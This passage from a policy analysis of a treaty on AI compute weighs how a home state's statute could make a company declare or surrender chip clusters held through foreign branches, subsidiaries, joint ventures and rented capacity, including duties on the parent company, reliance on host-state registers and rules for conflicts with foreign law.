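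| Chips of companies controlled in fact as well | 85,000 or 95,000 | The parent, as far as its rights in the joint venture allow |
| Chips subject to US export rules | Up to 100,000 | Suppliers, and owners who need American goods |

The totals include every chip the law would cover, but American officials could not collect them all, because only the first 50,000 are in buildings they can enter.

Moving from incorporation to majority ownership adds the most foreign chips (25,000) and is the step host states have objected to most. At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, those chips would have cost roughly $780 million, so paying a fixed fine of a few million dollars would be much cheaper than surrendering them. A penalty for each chip and each month of delay would be more effective, provided it stopped once the parent had done everything it could to comply.

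The joint venture may or may not be covered. The company's 40 per cent stake is below the usual threshold for ownership, but the company might choose the managers, buy most of the computing time or hold the administrator passwords. Under a test of control in fact, any of these could bring in all 10,000 chips. The statute should count the whole cluster or none of it, because the company cannot usefully surrender 40 per cent of a networked cluster. If the other partners' home states applied similar tests, the same 10,000 chips could be listed in three registers and counted as 30,000. Serial numbers would let the treaty agency remove the duplicates.

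The company could declare the rented chips and stop using them, but it could not hand them over. Export rules might cover the chips, although the United States would need new powers to demand their return. The rules might not apply to Chinese-designed chips made on Chinese equipment, so the last row gives a maximum.

These totals change if some of the host states join the treaty. Suppose the branch and the joint venture are in states that have joined, while the subsidiary and the rented chips are in states that have not. The United States would register the 50,000 chips at home, and the two host states would together register 20,000 on their own territory. Those 70,000 chips would be monitored without any American order to a foreign company. A duty on the parent would then be needed only for the subsidiary's 25,000.

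If the subsidiary's host state also joined, the monitored total would rise to 95,000, and each of those chips would be the responsibility of a government with power over the building that houses it. Persuading that state to join would achieve more than any wording in the American statute. Until it joined, the company would have a reason to put its next cluster there too, so the statute should restrict new shipments and financing to such sites from the day it takes effect.

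### A duty on the parent to cause compliance

A law can cover a foreign subsidiary by ordering its parent to use its influence, as Britain did with controllers of foreign companies in 1947. A clause for chips might read: "A person who can direct the use or disposal of a covered chip cluster outside the United States shall take every lawful step to have it declared and placed under approved monitoring." The words "can direct" cover a sole owner, a controlling minority shareholder and a company that holds the passwords, without requiring a court to decide the subsidiary's nationality.

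The main advantage is that the parent is in the home country, along with much of its money and information. A statute could require it to list the group's clusters within two weeks, well before the 120-day deadline, and then to instruct the subsidiary's board, vote its shares, stop sending computing work to undeclared sites and shut down whatever it can remotely. Requiring specific steps would be fairer than a general duty to succeed, because prosecutors could check whether the parent had voted its shares but might never know whether it had argued hard enough.

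A host state that objected to a direct order would probably object to this one too, and could stop it with a blocking law like Canada's or a court-appointed administrator. The duty might also harm local shareholders and lenders who had no part in the decision. A legislature could offer compensation for minority holdings, but this would make the rule more expensive and might encourage partners to hold out for a higher price.

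Like "can" in the British Act, "lawful" leaves it unclear whether the host state's law counts. The statute needs a separate rule on foreign law to settle this.

### Accepting the host party's declaration

If the host state has joined the treaty, the home state could treat the host's action as compliance. Under the clause, a cluster could count as surrendered once another party has registered it and the treaty agency has confirmed that monitoring is in place.

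This would remove most conflicts between parties, since the owner would deal with only one government. In the invented fleet, it would settle the status of the branch and the joint venture, including the awkward question of whether a 40 per cent shareholder has control.

The weakness is that the home state would depend on the host's competence and good faith. A party could join, promise a statute and take years to pass it, as many did under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies might prefer to put their clusters in such a state. A parent company should therefore still send its own government the serial numbers, so that the agency can compare them with the host's register. If a company reported 10,000 chips in a country whose register showed 6,000, inspectors could start with that discrepancy.

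The rule also needs a deadline earlier than the treaty's, because a parent that waited until day 120 to find out that the host had done nothing would be in breach immediately. If the host had not confirmed the cluster by day 60, for example, the parent's own duty would begin. The parent would then have two months to arrange monitoring or a transfer, and would have to notify the agency by day 106 of any shipment due to leave on day 120.

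If a host state later withdrew from the treaty, the clusters there would be in a non-party state, and the parent company's duty would revive when it was hardest to carry out. A remote off switch would help, but the host might see it as giving a foreign government control over its infrastructure and demand that the company give up the switch before operations began.

### Foreign law: an exception or a duty to seek permission

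The simplest rule for conflicts of law would excuse an owner whenever surrender would violate the law of the place where the chips are, as Title VII does for discrimination claims. Owners would know whether they had to surrender their chips, and directors would not have to risk prison in one country to obey the law of another. Other governments would also find the statute easier to accept, which might matter if the home state wanted them to join the treaty.

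But under that rule, one refused export licence could exempt all 25,000 of the subsidiary's chips. An exception is most defensible when it is narrow, for example when it covers only laws that existed before the treaty opened for signature and that apply to hardware generally. A government could not then protect chips from surrender by passing a special law, though an owner could still rely on an old export law.

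The alternative is to require the owner to apply for the export licence, or for consent to monitoring, within a fixed time and to send its home government a copy of the application and the reply. After a refusal, the owner would take whatever steps remained lawful and apply again at least every 90 days, the interval at which parties must update their registers. It would be punished for failing to apply or for sabotaging the application, but not for the host country's decision.

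This fits blocking rules such as the European Union's blocking statute and China's 2021 rules, which already let companies ask for permission to comply. An application would also make the host government reach a decision that other governments could see and respond to. If it refused, they could negotiate over that refusal, which is easier than disputing an owner's claim that local officials would never have agreed.

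A determined host state could answer every application with a request for more documents. The owner would remain in compliance at home, and the chips would keep running for as long as local law forbade the owner to switch them off. In some countries applying might itself be risky, because the authorities could treat it as an attempt to carry out a banned foreign order. The statute could excuse the owner from applying if an independent lawyer certified that risk, but a company with 25,000 chips to protect could probably find a lawyer willing to certify it.
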